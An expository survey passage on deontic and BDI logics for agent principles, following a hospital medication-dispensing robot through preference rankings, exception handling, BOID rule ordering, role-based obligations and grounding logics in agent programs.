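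With set inclusion, the definition of obligation also matters. The robot gives the dose in h3 and withholds it in h8, so if an obligation must hold in all the best histories, neither act is obligatory. *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics* (Parent, 2026) builds on a different rule, which makes φ obligatory if φ holds in some world and in every world at least as good as that one. Then d is obligatory because of h3, and ¬d is obligatory because of h8. But d ∧ ¬d is not obligatory, since it holds in no world, so the conflict does not make everything else obligatory too. This describes the robot's situation accurately, but the robot still has to decide what to do. The designer could also end the conflict by removing a principle, but that would change the robot's principles instead of ranking its options.

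### Telling an exception from a breach

A principle can sometimes give way to a more specific one without anyone doing wrong. Suppose the pharmacy closes on public holidays, and the hospital instructs the robot to give the doses due on those days without verification. Consider only evenings on which no pharmacist has verified the prescription, and let e mean that it is a public holiday. The requirements are then O(¬d) and O(d | e).

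The philosopher John Horty argued that rankings of worlds handle exceptions badly. His example is a rule of etiquette against eating with one's fingers, with an exception for asparagus. In the robot's case, suppose "obligatory" means "true in all the best worlds". The robot gives no dose on the best evenings overall, but it gives the dose on the best public holidays. If one of the best evenings overall were a public holiday, it would also be one of the best public holidays, so the robot would both give the dose and not give it. So none of the best evenings is a public holiday, and O(¬e) follows, which means that there ought to be no public holidays.

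Parent calls this the "fallacy of the prohibited exception". An earlier method by James Delgrande avoids it only by also losing the general obligation O(¬d). This loss, known as the drowning effect, means that no one can check whether the robot complied with the general rule on ordinary evenings.

Parent's solution is to rank worlds twice, by how normal they are and by how ideal they are. The normality ranking comes from statements such as "normally, it is not a public holiday." The ideality ranking uses set inclusion, as above, except that a general obligation does not count as broken in a world where a more specific obligation overrides it.

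| Evening | Normality | Obligations broken |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day, no dose | Normal | None |
| Ordinary day, dose | Normal | The general rule |
| Public holiday, dose | Exceptional | None |
| Public holiday, no dose | Exceptional | The holiday rule |

To decide whether φ is obligatory given ψ, one takes the most normal ψ-worlds where φ is true and the most normal ψ-worlds where φ is false. The obligation holds if at least one world in the first group is such that no world in the second group is as good or better. This gives the right results:

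- **O(¬d) is true.** The most normal evenings with and without a dose are both on ordinary days, and only giving the dose breaks a rule.
- **O(d | e) is true and O(¬d | e) is false.** On a public holiday, only withholding the dose breaks a rule.
- **O(¬e) is false.** A public holiday on which the robot gives the dose breaks no rule, so it is as good as the best ordinary day.

If the comparison included every evening instead of only the most normal ones, O(¬d) would fail, because a dose on a public holiday is as good as no dose on an ordinary day.

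The two rankings use different methods because exceptions affect them differently. Suppose people normally do not eat asparagus, but normally do at a certain restaurant. Someone who eats there without ordering it goes against the more specific expectation, which is stranger than going against the general one. Parent therefore compares worlds first by the most specific expectations they go against, and uses more general ones only to break ties. This method would be wrong for obligations. A robot that follows the holiday rule has done nothing wrong, so its evening should count as no worse than an evening when the rule never applied.

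One obligation overrides another in this system if the two are incompatible, the overriding one has a more specific condition, and the general one can still be satisfied when that condition holds. The third test keeps contrary-to-duty obligations from acting as exceptions, which would let the robot cancel a prohibition just by breaking it. Suppose the hospital adds, "If you give an unverified dose, give half the usual amount." This rule is incompatible with giving no dose and has a more specific condition, but it does not override the prohibition because a robot that gives a dose cannot also give none.

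van der Torre and Tan (2013), in *An Update Semantics for Defeasible Obligations*, also use separate rankings for normality and ideality. Their example is a regulation by which a cottage must have no fence, a cottage beside a cliff must have a white fence, and any fence must be white. A white fence beside a cliff is an exception, but a white fence anywhere else is a violation. They treat a breach as a violation unless a more specific obligation overrides the one broken, so that offenders have few chances to pass off a crime as an unusual case. Their system has practical drawbacks. It gives the intended result only if the general rule comes before the exception, and checking what follows from a set of rules means trying every order. For ten rules, there are more than 3.6 million orders.

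They also distinguish cancelled obligations from outweighed ones. The rule against fences does not apply beside a cliff, whereas a person who breaks a promise to prevent a disaster still had some obligation to keep it. A public holiday cancels the robot's need for verification, so the robot has nothing to put right afterwards. But if the robot avoids giving an unverified dose by falsely recording a refusal, Principle 2 still applies and the robot ought to correct the record as soon as it can.

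In Parent's system, obligations extend to special circumstances by default. Until the hospital adds the holiday rule, the robot infers that it must withhold unverified doses on public holidays too. This lets the designer state a general principle and add exceptions as they arise. But Parent leaves priorities among obligations to future work, so the system cannot express that Principle 1 matters more than Principle 2.

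Parent also connects the ideality ranking to constrained input/output logic, which finds the largest sets of explicit rules consistent with the facts and keeps the conclusions that all these sets support. If the record is false, the largest such set from the robot's first two principles contains only Principle 1, so the output is d → v. Parent proves that the two approaches agree whenever the designer leaves out normality, defines obligations by all the best worlds, and rewrites each rule to exclude its exceptions.

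### BOID and the order of rules

The rankings above compare complete worlds. An agent can also settle conflicts by applying its rules in a fixed order. Broersen, Dastani and colleagues (2001), in *The BOID Architecture*, give an agent separate rules for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. Each rule has the form "if a, then b". The agent starts with its observations and builds up a consistent set of conclusions, called an extension:

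1. A rule is applicable if its condition is in the set and the negation of its conclusion is not.
2. The agent applies the applicable rule with the highest priority and adds the conclusion to the set.
3. It repeats this until no rule adds anything new.

An agent's type is defined by the order in which it applies the four kinds of rule, and the letters of its name show that order. A BOID agent, for example, applies beliefs first, then obligations, intentions and desires. There are 24 possible orders, but Broersen and colleagues consider only the six that begin with beliefs, which they call realistic. Social agents put obligations before desires, selfish agents do the reverse, and stable agents put existing intentions before both.

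Suppose the robot has observed that the prescription is unverified (¬v). That afternoon, when it still expected verification, it formed the intention to give the dose. It has these rules:

- **Belief:** if it gives no dose, the patient stays in pain (s).
- **Obligations:** if the prescription is unverified, give no dose (Principle 1), and file a truthful record (Principle 2).
- **Intention:** give the dose.
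- **Desire:** give the dose.

Keeping beliefs first and reversing the other three turns BOID into BDIO.

| Step | BOID | BDIO |
|---|---|---|
| Start | ¬v | ¬v |
| 1 | Principle 1 adds ¬d | The desire adds d |
| 2 | The belief adds s | The intention adds nothing new |
| 3 | Principle 2 adds t | d blocks Principle 1 |
| 4 | ¬d blocks the intention and the desire | Principle 2 adds t |
| Result | h7: no dose, truthful record | h3: unverified dose, truthful record |

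A social agent can still break its principles. A BIOD agent counts as social because obligations come before desires, but its earlier intention adds d before Principle 1 can apply, so the robot gives the unverified dose. Of the six realistic types, only BOID and BODI withhold the dose. A principle therefore has to come before both intentions and desires.

Reversing all four letters would put beliefs last. Broersen and colleagues exclude such orders because they produce wishful thinking. In their example, a person wants a long vacation but cannot get time off work. If desires come first, the person's conclusions still include the vacation.

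BOID also handles the case where the record is already false. The observation ¬t blocks Principle 2 without affecting Principle 1, and a rule such as "if the record is false, send a correction" still applies. However, the blocked obligation does not appear in the extension, so anyone checking whether the robot broke a principle must also look at the unused rules.

Conflicts between two principles are harder, because both are obligations and the agent's type does not rank them. The designer can give every rule its own priority, or let the agent build several extensions and choose one. Broersen and colleagues use an example from Dignum and colleagues to show why the agent should complete the extensions before choosing. Al has promised incompatible tasks to Bob and Chris, and he ought to tell Bob if he does not intend to do Bob's task. Al cannot judge from the two promises alone how much it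 would matter if he let Bob down without telling him, so he has to work out the further consequences of each choice. Broersen and colleagues list several ways of choosing, including picking at random and preferring extensions that satisfy more desires, but say that all have drawbacks.

Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2022), in *BOID*, extend the architecture to include the reasons for a priority. In their example, someone on the way to meet a friend for lunch sees a drowning child. The original BOID could give the duty to help a higher priority, but it would not represent why. The new version has rules that link a purpose to an act, such as "to save a life, help the child" and "to avoid breaking a promise, meet the friend". The agent can then compare saving a life with keeping a promise, instead of two numbers the designer chose in advance. For the robot, the purposes would be preventing harmful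 medication and relieving pain. The designer still has to decide which purpose matters more, but that decision can now be inspected. The paper's default agent type puts beliefs first, obligations and intentions level with each other, and desires last, so it would not protect Principle 1 from the robot's earlier intention to give the dose.

### Sequences of acceptable outcomes

BOID starts with separate intentions and desires and then resolves the conflicts between them. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2015), in *The Rationale behind the Concept of Goal*, derive these attitudes from a single list of outcomes in order of preference. The symbol ⊙ means "or, failing that". In their example, Alice would like to visit John on Saturday, or failing that her parents, or failing that watch a film at home:

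saturday ⇒ visit_John ⊙ visit_parents ⊙ watch_movie

The agent's beliefs and obligations then determine how far down the list it has to go. Suppose the robot responds to a patient in pain with this sequence: give the prescribed medicine ⊙ give a substitute from stock ⊙ call a nurse. The dispenser has run out of the prescribed medicine, and the robot must not give the substitute because no pharmacist has verified it.

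| Attitude | Outcomes it covers | In the robot's case |
|---|---|---|
| Desire | Every outcome on the list | All three |
| Goal | The most preferred outcome | Give the prescribed medicine |
| Intention | The first outcome that beliefs do not rule out | Give the substitute |
| Social intention | The first outcome that neither beliefs nor obligations rule out | Call a nurse |

The table assumes that no stronger rule opposes any of the outcomes. The robot keeps its principle only if it acts on its social intentions, and Governatori and colleagues let the agent or its designer decide whether it does. Unlike in Rao and Georgeff's logic, an agent here can intend something that was never its goal, because the goal was its first choice and the intention is a fallback.

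Obligations can also form sequences. A driver must cause no damage, or failing that pay compensation, or failing that face foreclosure. The robot's rule could be "file a truthful record ⊙ send a correction ⊙ notify the auditor", where each obligation takes effect when the robot has broken the one before it. A false record then makes the correction obligatory. The obligation to be truthful remains derivable, so there is still evidence of the breach, unlike in BOID. The logic treats an obligation as broken if it can show that the agent's facts and rules do not establish compliance, so a robot with no evidence that its record is truthful would also have to send a correction.

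The language is more limited than that of the possible-worlds logics. Conclusions must be simple statements or their negations, so the designer has to write Principle 1 as "if the prescription is unverified, give no dose" instead of O(d → v). But Governatori and colleagues prove that the time to compute all of the agent's attitudes grows linearly with the size of its rule set.

Unresolved conflicts can still leave the agent stuck. Suppose Principle 1 forbids tonight's dose, Principle 3 requires it, and the designer has not said which is stronger. The logic then derives neither obligation. If the robot's sequence is "give the dose ⊙ call a nurse", it cannot form a social intention to give the dose, because Principle 1 opposes it. It also cannot move on to calling a nurse, because that requires a proof that the dose is impossible or forbidden. If the designer ranks Principle 1 above Principle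 3, the logic can prove that the dose is forbidden, and the robot calls a nurse.

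## Constraints that come with a role

Some conflicts arise because one agent holds two roles. A role is a position that different agents can fill, together with the goals, obligations or permissions it brings to whoever holds it. For example, a hospital writes most of its rules for roles, such as what the dispenser must do and what the auditor must not do, and these rules apply to whichever person or machine has the job at the time.

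Let In(x, r) mean that agent x holds role r, and let O_x mean "x ought to see to it that". If the dispenser has to give the dose due at eight, the rule is:

In(x, dispenser) → O_x(d)

The rule is true of every agent x, but it requires something only of agents that hold the role. If the robot hands over to a nurse at seven, In(robot, dispenser) becomes false and In(nurse, dispenser) becomes true. The nurse now has the duty, although the rule hasn't changed. The robot's two principles have no role condition, so they apply whatever role it holds.

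Boella and van der Torre, in *From the Theory of Mind to the Construction of Social Reality*, describe a role as a fictional agent with its own beliefs and goals. These beliefs and goals show how the real agent in the role should behave, which may differ from how people predict it will behave. For example, ward staff can expect the dispenser to give medicine on time while predicting that the robot filling that role tonight will be late. People can have expectations of each other without roles, but a role is always part of an organisation, which defines it to describe its own structure.

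### Roles that rank an agent's goals

Cavedon and Sonenberg (1998), in *On social commitment, roles and preferred goals*, use roles to explain how an agent sets priorities among its goals. Their framework builds on work by Bell and Huang on goal hierarchies. According to Panzarasa, Jennings and Norman (2001), in *Social Mental Shaping*, it includes these two expressions:

- **RoleGoal(r, φ)** means that adopting role r involves adopting the goal φ. The agent is then committed to φ towards the other agents in the relationships that go with the role.
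- **Influence(a, ⟨r, n⟩, ⟨r′, n′⟩)** means that role r in relationship n has more influence on agent a than role r′ in relationship n′.

Suppose the robot dispenses medicine for a ward and audits records for the hospital's safety office. The dispenser role brings the goal d, and the auditor role brings the goal ¬d, because an auditor should not check its own work. If the auditor role has more influence, the robot withholds the dose. Another robot could rank the roles the other way, since each agent has its own ranking. A robot that dispenses on two wards could put one ward's requests first, since the ranking also depends on the relationship.

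The result resembles Khan and Lespérance's priority levels, except that the designer ranks roles instead of individual goals. Ranking roles takes less work but is less precise. If the ranking covers every goal of a role, a minor auditing task like a weekly summary outranks an urgent dose. Influence also compares only roles, so a principle that does not come from any role needs a separate place above them.

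### Roles that supply beliefs, goals and intentions

In Cavedon and Sonenberg's framework, an agent is expected to adopt all the goals of its role. Panzarasa and colleagues consider this too strict. In their logic, a role has beliefs, goals and intentions, but only the intentions are mandatory. A secretary may have to handle the boss's letters but can decide whether to be friendly to colleagues. Roles have no desires in this logic, because desires reflect the freedom of an agent that can reason for itself. An earlier version of the logic, in *Modeling Sociality in the BDI Framework* (Panzarasa, Norman and Jennings, 1999), allowed roles to supply desires as well.

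Goals are optional because a rule requiring them would be easy to escape: other agents cannot observe whether an agent has adopted a goal, and goals in this logic are only loosely connected to behaviour. A designer who wants a role to impose a principle should therefore make it an intention of the role. If Principle 1 were only a goal of the dispenser role, the robot could take the role without adopting the principle.

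Let Att stand for a belief, goal or intention, and RoleAtt for the same attitude as part of a role. Leaving out references to time, role r influences agent a to have an attitude towards φ under this condition:

Infl(Att(a, φ), r) ↔ RoleAtt(r, φ) ∧ BEL(a, RoleAtt(r, φ)) ∧ In(a, r) ∧ (In(a, r) → Att(a, φ))

The attitude must be part of the role, the agent must believe that it is, the agent must hold the role, and holding the role must imply having the attitude. Two axioms use this definition:

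1. RoleInt(r, φ) ∧ BEL(a, RoleInt(r, φ)) ∧ In(a, r) → Infl(INTEND(a, φ), r)
2. Infl(Att(a, φ), r) → Att(a, φ)

Together they imply that an agent intends φ if it holds a role, φ is one of the role's intentions, and the agent believes this. A robot that has never received the dispenser's job description therefore acquires none of the role's intentions. The job description may still apply to the robot as a norm.

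The definition of influence does not require the role to be the source of the attitude. Its last two conditions require only that the agent holds the role and has the attitude. Suppose the robot's manufacturer gave it the intention to verify every dose before it became a dispenser. Once the robot learns that the role includes the same intention, the definition counts the role as an influence. Panzarasa and colleagues accept this because the role gives the agent another reason to keep the intention. But the formula does not represent reasons, so it cannot be used to determine whether the robot should keep the intention after leaving the role.

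The 1999 definition had only the last condition, In(a, r) → Att(a, φ). If the arrow has its usual logical meaning, this condition is true of any agent that does not hold the role, so every role would count as influencing every such agent. The conditions added in 2001 remove this problem.

A role's attitudes may contradict one another. For example, a managing director may face opposing expectations from the finance director and the marketing director. An agent's own intentions, however, must be consistent. If the dispenser role includes the intention d and the auditor role includes ¬d, a robot that held both roles and knew what they involved would have to intend both d and ¬d, so the logic has no model of such a robot. Panzarasa and colleagues say that an agent should adopt its mandatory attitudes and drop or modify any that conflict with them, but this rule does not help when both attitudes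 are mandatory. They leave the choice between competing roles to future work.

An agent may also adopt an attitude because it believes another agent has it, if the two are in a social relationship. Two agents are in a social relationship if they hold related roles and mutually believe that they do, which means that each believes it, each believes that each believes it, and so on without end.

| Attitude | Name | Example |
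|---|---|---|
| Desire | Imitation | A husband adopts his wife's desires |
| Goal | Adoption | A salesman adopts a rival's goal of selling ten policies in a week |
| Intention | Adhesion | A secretary adopts the boss's intention to have a report finished on time |
| Belief | Exploitation | A delivery worker relies on the driver's beliefs about the day's schedule |

Authority can make adhesion mandatory, but the axiom covers only intentions that the person in authority also has. Exploitation saves effort but can weaken a principle. For example, if a norm forbids a robot to give a dose unless it believes the prescription is verified, the robot can satisfy the norm by adopting a nurse's belief that it is verified, even if neither of them has checked the log.

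Panzarasa and colleagues tested the effects of such relationships in a simulated sale of a private company. The seller could offer shares to small investors and could also look for an active investor to buy a controlling block. They programmed agents for the seller and both kinds of investor, and compared five strategies:

- **Sequential 1:** negotiate with the active investor, then offer the remaining shares to small investors.
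- **Sequential 2:** sell to small investors first, then offer the controlling block to the active investor.
- **Sequential 2 with influence:** use the same order, but give the active investor detailed support for the price, such as the price already agreed with others.
- **Parallel:** negotiate with both at once.
- **Public offering:** sell only to small investors.

Panzarasa and colleagues varied the seller's flexibility (how far it would move from its ideal price) from 0 to 0.5. The paper plots revenue as curves on a scale from 500 to 1,400, without exact values. With an inflexible seller, Sequential 1 and the plain version of Sequential 2 performed poorly. They suggest that the first negotiation raised the seller's expectations, so it would not lower its price enough to reach a second agreement. Adding influence to Sequential 2 let the seller be less flexible and earn more. At medium and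 high flexibility, the public offering brought in the least revenue.

The two versions of Sequential 2 are the most useful comparison because they differ in what the seller tells the active investor. The result suggests that beliefs passed between agents can affect a negotiation, at least under this simulation's rules. The experiment did not test mandatory intentions, which a principle attached to a role would depend on.

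### Roles that create obligations to another agent

A duty may be owed to someone in particular. *On Commitments, Roles, and Obligations* (Fasli, 2002) distinguishes general obligations from obligations to a single counterparty, and explains how roles create the latter. Fasli (2004), in *Formal Systems ∧ Agent-Based Social Simulation = ⊥?*, defines the link through social commitments. SCom(i, j, φ) means that agent i is committed to agent j to bring about φ. For two individuals, it is equivalent to the following four conditions together:

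- i has an obligation to j to bring about φ.
- j has a right over i, such as the right to impose a sanction if i drops the obligation.
- i intends φ.
- i and j mutually believe all of this.

RoleSCom(r, φ) means that role r involves a social commitment to φ. The role axiom is:

RoleSCom(r, φ) ∧ In(i, r, n) → there are an agent j, different from i, and a role r′ such that In(j, r′, n) ∧ SCom(i, j, φ)

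Here n is the relationship between the two roles. If the robot is the dispenser and the other role is charge nurse, the robot has an obligation to the charge nurse to give the dose, and the nurse may take the robot off the round if it drops this obligation. The patient needs the medicine but has no right under this commitment. A designer who wants the patient to have such a right must add a relationship between dispenser and patient.

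Fasli's axiom also prevents an agent from holding a role with social commitments unless someone else holds a matching role. Panzarasa and colleagues' logic, by contrast, allows a secretary to have the goal of fulfilling the boss's goals even when nobody is the boss. In Fasli's logic, if the ward has no charge nurse tonight, the robot cannot be its dispenser. Since Fasli's agents can also be groups, a designer could avoid the problem by giving the matching role to the ward's staff as a whole.

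Fasli illustrates the framework with John, a doctoral student who plays football for the Aces every Sunday. On Friday his supervisor, Sandy, asks him to finish a conference paper by Monday. Sandy has the right to hold back his progress if he doesn't, and the team has the right to exclude him if he misses the match. John prefers exclusion to slow progress, so he writes the paper and tells the team that he cannot play. The Aces have a lenient policy, which lets them choose whether to impose the sanction, and they let him stay. A team with a strict policy would always try to impose it.

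This outcome conflicts with the role axiom. John is still a player, and the role of player involves a commitment to play, so the axiom implies that he is still committed to the match, even though he has just dropped that commitment. Fasli acknowledges that the logic cannot express change over time. One repair is to apply the axiom only when an agent takes on a role. The commitment would then last until the agent met or dropped it, and the agent could drop it without leaving the role.

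John's preference causes a further problem. Fasli's axiom for preferences is:

Pref(i, φ, ψ) → BEL(i, optional ◊φ) ∧ ¬BEL(i, optional ◊ψ)

An agent that prefers φ to ψ therefore believes that φ is an option and does not believe that ψ is. John also follows what Fasli calls a reliable strategy, which has the same release condition as single-minded commitment, so preferring the paper is enough to release him from the match. Fasli intends preferences only for dilemmas in which the agent cannot have both, but the axiom does not require a dilemma. If a robot preferred a quick round to truthful records, it would no longer believe that truthful records were an option, and it could drop its commitment to them. A principle needs a stricter release condition, based on evidence that compliance is impossible.

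### The same act in different roles

A designer can attach a role to an act as well as to the agent that performs it. Let g(r) mean that the robot gives the dose while acting as r. Both g(dispenser) and g(auditor) imply d, since the patient gets the medicine either way. But the hospital can permit g(dispenser) and forbid g(auditor).

The original eight histories do not specify the robot's role. To use the role in a filter, the designer has to split h1 into two histories, one where the robot gives the verified dose as dispenser and one where it gives the dose as auditor. The filter can then keep one and remove the other. In ordinary deontic logic, d would still be permitted, so "the robot may give the dose" is true but leaves out the role in which it may do so.

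With roles attached to acts, "an auditor must not give the dose" has two possible meanings.

| Auditor's rule | Formula | Dose given as dispenser | Dose given as auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not give the dose as part of auditing | ¬g(auditor) | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Do not give the dose in any role | ¬d | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The narrow rule lets the robot hold both roles and give the dose as dispenser. This is reasonable if the hospital only wants to stop auditors from using their access to records to hand out medicine. To stop robots from auditing their own work, the hospital needs the broad rule, which applies to everything the holder does. Under the narrow rule, the robot could give the dose as dispenser and then approve the record as auditor.

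The narrow rule also needs a reliable way to identify which role an agent is acting in. If the robot could choose its role label after giving a dose, it could describe any forbidden dose as the work of a dispenser. The hospital could identify the role by the login used to open the medicine cabinet, provided that the robot cannot switch logins to avoid a rule.

Conference reviewing has the same structure. Günay and Yolum, in *Engineering Conflict-Free Multiagent Systems*, consider a researcher who is both an author and a programme committee member. Authors must not see other authors' papers, but committee members may read the ones assigned to them. Günay and Yolum let the committee member's commitment override the author's, so the ban no longer applies. If the ban covers only what the researcher does as an author, no override is needed, and the researcher still may not read a paper to improve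 a competing one.

### Taking on and leaving a role

An agent can hold a role without acting on it, as a nurse does between shifts. Günay and Yolum report that Odell and colleagues defined separate operations for assigning a role to an agent, activating it, suspending it and removing it. Günay and Yolum also describe a model by Dastani, Dignum and Dignum in which a role is a set of goals and plans, and norms mainly generate goals to achieve and goals to avoid.

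The possible-worlds approach can represent these operations as changes to the set of histories the robot may choose from. The robot's principles leave the set P = {h1, h5, h7}, as before. Let D = {h1, h2, h3, h4} be the set of histories in which it gives the dose. While the dispenser role is active, the robot chooses from P ∩ D, the histories in both sets.

| Step | The goal of giving the dose | Histories open to choice |
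|---|---|---|
| Before the robot takes the role | Absent | h1, h5, h7 |
| It takes the role in the afternoon | Stored but inactive | h1, h5, h7 |
| It activates the role for the evening shift | Active | h1 |
| It suspends the role to deal with an emergency | Stored but inactive | h1, h5, h7 |
| It leaves the role | Absent | h1, h5, h7 |

The robot has to store P and D separately. If it kept only the result, h1, it would still have the goal of giving the dose after leaving the role, because it could not tell whether its principles or its job had excluded h5 and h7. Separate storage also deals with goals that have more than one source. If the dispenser role includes Principle 1 and the robot already has it as a principle of its own, leaving the role removes only the role's copy, and P still excludes h3 and h4.

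However, if Principle 1 comes only from the role, the robot is no longer bound by it after leaving the role. The robot could resign as dispenser, give an unverified dose and take the job again without breaking any requirement that applied to it at the time. A designer can prevent this by giving the principle to the robot directly or by reserving the medicine cabinet for the current dispenser. Requirements such as the order of patient visits can stay with the role, since nobody needs the robot to follow them after it leaves.

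Rules about leaving a role can help too, but Fasli's are weak. An agent may drop a role because it has fulfilled its commitments or because it can no longer fulfil them, for example when the role conflicts with a more important one or simply no longer benefits the agent. Fasli's formula requires the agent to inform its counterparty that it has left, but doesn't require the counterparty to agree.

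A role can end before its duties are done. In Günay and Yolum's model, a role has a label, a set of commitments, and conditions that make it active or passive. The committee member's role becomes active when submissions close and passive when the authors learn the results. Günay and Yolum leave open whether a member who has not finished reviewing by then has broken a commitment, since the role no longer binds them. Suppose the robot files a false record and its shift ends before it sends a correction. If the duty to correct belongs only to the active role, the end of the shift cancels it. The hospital could pass the duty to the next dispenser, but that dispenser may not know that the record is false. It is safer to leave the duty with the robot until it sends the correction or another agent accepts the task.

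### When one agent holds two conflicting roles

The dispenser and auditor roles show how requirements that are acceptable individually can conflict when combined. Suppose the auditor's rule is the broad one, so the auditor must not give the dose in any role. The robot keeps both of its principles throughout.

| Active roles | Added requirement | Permitted histories |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | h1, h5, h7 |
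| Dispenser | d | h1 |
| Auditor | ¬d | h5, h7 |
| Both | d and ¬d | None |

The robot has at least one permitted action under either role alone, but none under both together. It could refuse the second role, rank the roles or hold them at different times.

Refusal is the simplest solution. If the robot is already the dispenser and turns down the auditor's job, it can choose h1 without breaking any requirement. However, it has to know what the new role involves before accepting it, and the hospital has to find another auditor. The logics of Panzarasa and colleagues and of Fasli both support refusal. In both, a robot that knowingly held the two roles would intend d and ¬d, and neither logic allows inconsistent intentions.

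Ranking the roles leaves the robot in both jobs. If the dispenser role comes first, the robot chooses h1 and breaks the auditor's rule. If the auditor role comes first, it chooses h5 or h7 and leaves the dispenser's task undone. As with the violation rankings, the order determines which requirement the robot breaks, but both requirements still apply. Ranking is acceptable when two roles clash by accident, as when John's paper was due on the weekend of a match. It defeats the purpose of roles that the hospital has deliberately separated, because a robot that audits its own doses is no longer an independent check if the dispenser role always comes first.

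Holding the roles at different times works if each rule applies only while its role is active. The robot can give the dose as dispenser at eight, then start auditing at ten and give no medicine from then on. d then has to refer to a particular time, because "gives a dose at eight" and "gives no dose from ten onwards" are compatible. But an auditor's independence usually depends on the past as well. If nobody may audit a dose they have given, the robot still may not audit the eight o'clock dose at ten. The hospital would have to assign it the records of another ward.

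Günay and Yolum provide a test that a designer can use before any agent takes a role. They write every obligation or prohibition as a commitment C(x, y, q, p), in which x is committed to y to bring about p if q holds. Two commitments of the same agent conflict if they pass both of these checks:

1. Their conditions can hold together. There is no statement that one condition implies and the other rules out.
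2. Their results cannot hold together. There is a statement that one result implies and the other rules out.

Two roles are mutually exclusive if a commitment of one conflicts with a commitment of the other and neither commitment overrides the other. For example, a conference's programme chair has to assign reviewers, which requires seeing the authors' names, but under blind review a committee member must not see them. Günay and Yolum conclude that the same agent cannot hold both roles.

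To apply the test to the robot, it helps to improve the dispenser's rule. As it stands, the rule requires a dose even when the prescription is unverified, which conflicts with Principle 1. A better rule requires the dose only if a pharmacist has verified it:

- C(dispenser, charge nurse, v, d)
- C(auditor, safety office, ⊤, ¬d)

The symbol ⊤ means that the auditor's commitment has no condition, so it still applies when there is verification. Since d contradicts ¬d, the commitments then conflict. Unless one overrides the other, the roles are mutually exclusive.

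The improved rule also changes the permitted histories. The dispenser may now choose h1 or h7, the auditor may choose h5 or h7, and an agent with both roles may choose h7. On an evening without verification, the robot can hold both roles and break neither rule. The test still detects a conflict because it checks whether both commitments could become active, not whether some history satisfies both. This caution is useful when the robot cannot control verification. But the test identifies roles that can come into conflict, so Günay and Yolum's conjecture that one agent cannot hold them together is too strong.

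A designer can remove some conflicts by stating more precisely when a duty or ban applies. In Günay and Yolum's example, a committee member must review assigned papers but must not review papers by colleagues. These commitments conflict if the chair assigns a colleague's paper. Limiting the duty to assigned papers not written by colleagues removes the conflict. Similarly, the dispenser's duty could apply only when the robot is not auditing that ward, and the auditor's ban only when it is. The roles then pass the test, but nobody has a duty to give the medicine on nights when the robot audits the ward.

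The test also compares commitments in pairs, so it can miss problems that involve several at once. A reviewer who receives five papers but has time for only three can't review them all, even though no two of the reviews contradict each other. Günay and Yolum handle such shortages with a separate notion, feasibility. A set of commitments is feasible at a given moment if the system can reach a later state in which the agents have fulfilled all of them.

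Feasibility works for tasks that an agent can complete, but not for standing requirements. Günay and Yolum also allow commitments to maintain a condition, such as keeping a conference website running, which end only when the creditor releases the debtor. Like standing goals, these commitments are never completed, so a set containing one would never count as feasible. A designer who adds the robot's principles to its role commitments should instead ask whether the robot can complete its tasks without breaking any standing requirement.

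If the commitments are infeasible, the agent may delegate some of them, compensate for a breach or follow an order of preference that the designer included in the role. A professor whose lecture clashes with a conference could ask a teaching assistant to give the lecture, or give it later. Before delegating, the professor has to check that the assistant can lecture and is free at that time. The robot could likewise ask a nurse to give the dose while it audits the ward. The patient would get the medicine, and the robot would not be checking its own work. It could not delegate Principle 1 this way, because a nurse who verifies her own doses does nothing to make the robot's doses safe.

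## Enforcing and checking principles in agent programs

A hospital can rely on a robot's principles only if the robot's program follows them. A BDI program stores its beliefs as a set of facts, its goals as events to respond to, and its know-how as a library of plans. It contains no possible worlds, so a designer who inspects the medication robot's program may find an entry such as "not verified" and several plans for giving medicine, but nothing that shows which worlds are goal-accessible.

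Possible-worlds models usually take accessibility relations as given, without explaining how to work them out from the state of a program. This is the grounding problem. If a designer proves that every agent satisfying certain axioms keeps Principle 1, the proof applies to the robot only if its program satisfies those axioms, and the logic provides no way to check this. In *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics*, Yadav and Sardina (2012) describe a related gap, which is that traditional BDI logics do not represent an agent's plans and so are generally too weak to describe what the agent can do.

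### Computing worlds from stored beliefs

One reply is to calculate the worlds from the program's data. *A Computationally Grounded Framework for Cognitive Attitudes (extended version)* (de Lima, Lorini and colleagues, 2024) defines a state as the facts that are true, together with a belief base for each agent, which is the set of formulas the agent explicitly believes. An agent considers a state possible if every formula in its belief base is true there. If the robot's belief base contains only ¬v, the robot considers h3, h4, h7 and h8 possible. These are the same four histories as before, but now they follow from an entry stored in the belief base.

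An agent's desires also come from its belief base. The language has special statements *good* and *bad* for each agent, which mean that the agent is rewarded or punished. An agent that explicitly believes α → *bad* is repelled by every state in which α is true. The designer can therefore store Principle 1 as (d ∧ ¬v) → *bad*, which makes h3 and h4 repulsive. If the robot also believes ¬v, it is "realistically repelled" by giving the dose, because h3 and h4 are the only histories it considers possible in which it does so. If it believes v instead, the principle gives it no reason to avoid giving the dose.

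The framework has no operator for intention, so it does not determine what the robot will do. It also gives an odd result for cases the robot believes are impossible. If the robot believes that its record will be truthful, it counts as both realistically attracted to and realistically repelled by a false record, because none of the states it considers possible contains one.

Storing a principle as a belief makes its influence depend on other beliefs. de Lima and colleagues give the example of Bob, who would rather not tidy his room. His mother can threaten to ban television, promise chocolate crepes, or persuade him that tidying is not necessarily tiring, and any two of these are enough to reverse his preference. Similarly, if someone convinces the robot that giving the dose brings a reward (d → *good*), it becomes attracted to h3 and h4 as well as repelled by them. In the framework, this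 is ambivalence, which is much weaker than a principle.

### Running the logic as a program

A designer can also avoid a gap between specification and program by running the logical specification directly. *Exploring the Future with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Fisher and Ghidini, 2008) describes an interpreter that takes rules about the present and the next moment and builds a history, state by state, in which all the rules are true. If the interpreter reaches a contradiction, it goes back and tries another option.

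Their example is a car with a rule that, at any future time, it cannot both have failed to start and be moving. Under Principle 1, which has the same form, the robot cannot both give a dose and lack verification at any future time. Principle 1 covers only future moments, so the designer needs another rule for the initial state. The interpreter keeps the agent's unmet goals in a list, which the agent can reorder by importance or by what it has plans for. Rules like Principle 1 limit which histories the interpreter may build, and the agent cannot move them down the list because they are not on it.

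However, the interpreter can also choose facts that a real agent does not control. In the example, it first tries a future in which the engine fails, finds that the car could then never move as required, and goes back to make the engine start. A robot that ran Principle 1 this way might satisfy it by making v true, although only the pharmacist can verify a prescription. The designer has to let only the environment set such facts. The interpreter also cannot undo a message it has already broadcast when it goes back. The robot likewise cannot undo a dose, so it has to find any conflict before it gives one.

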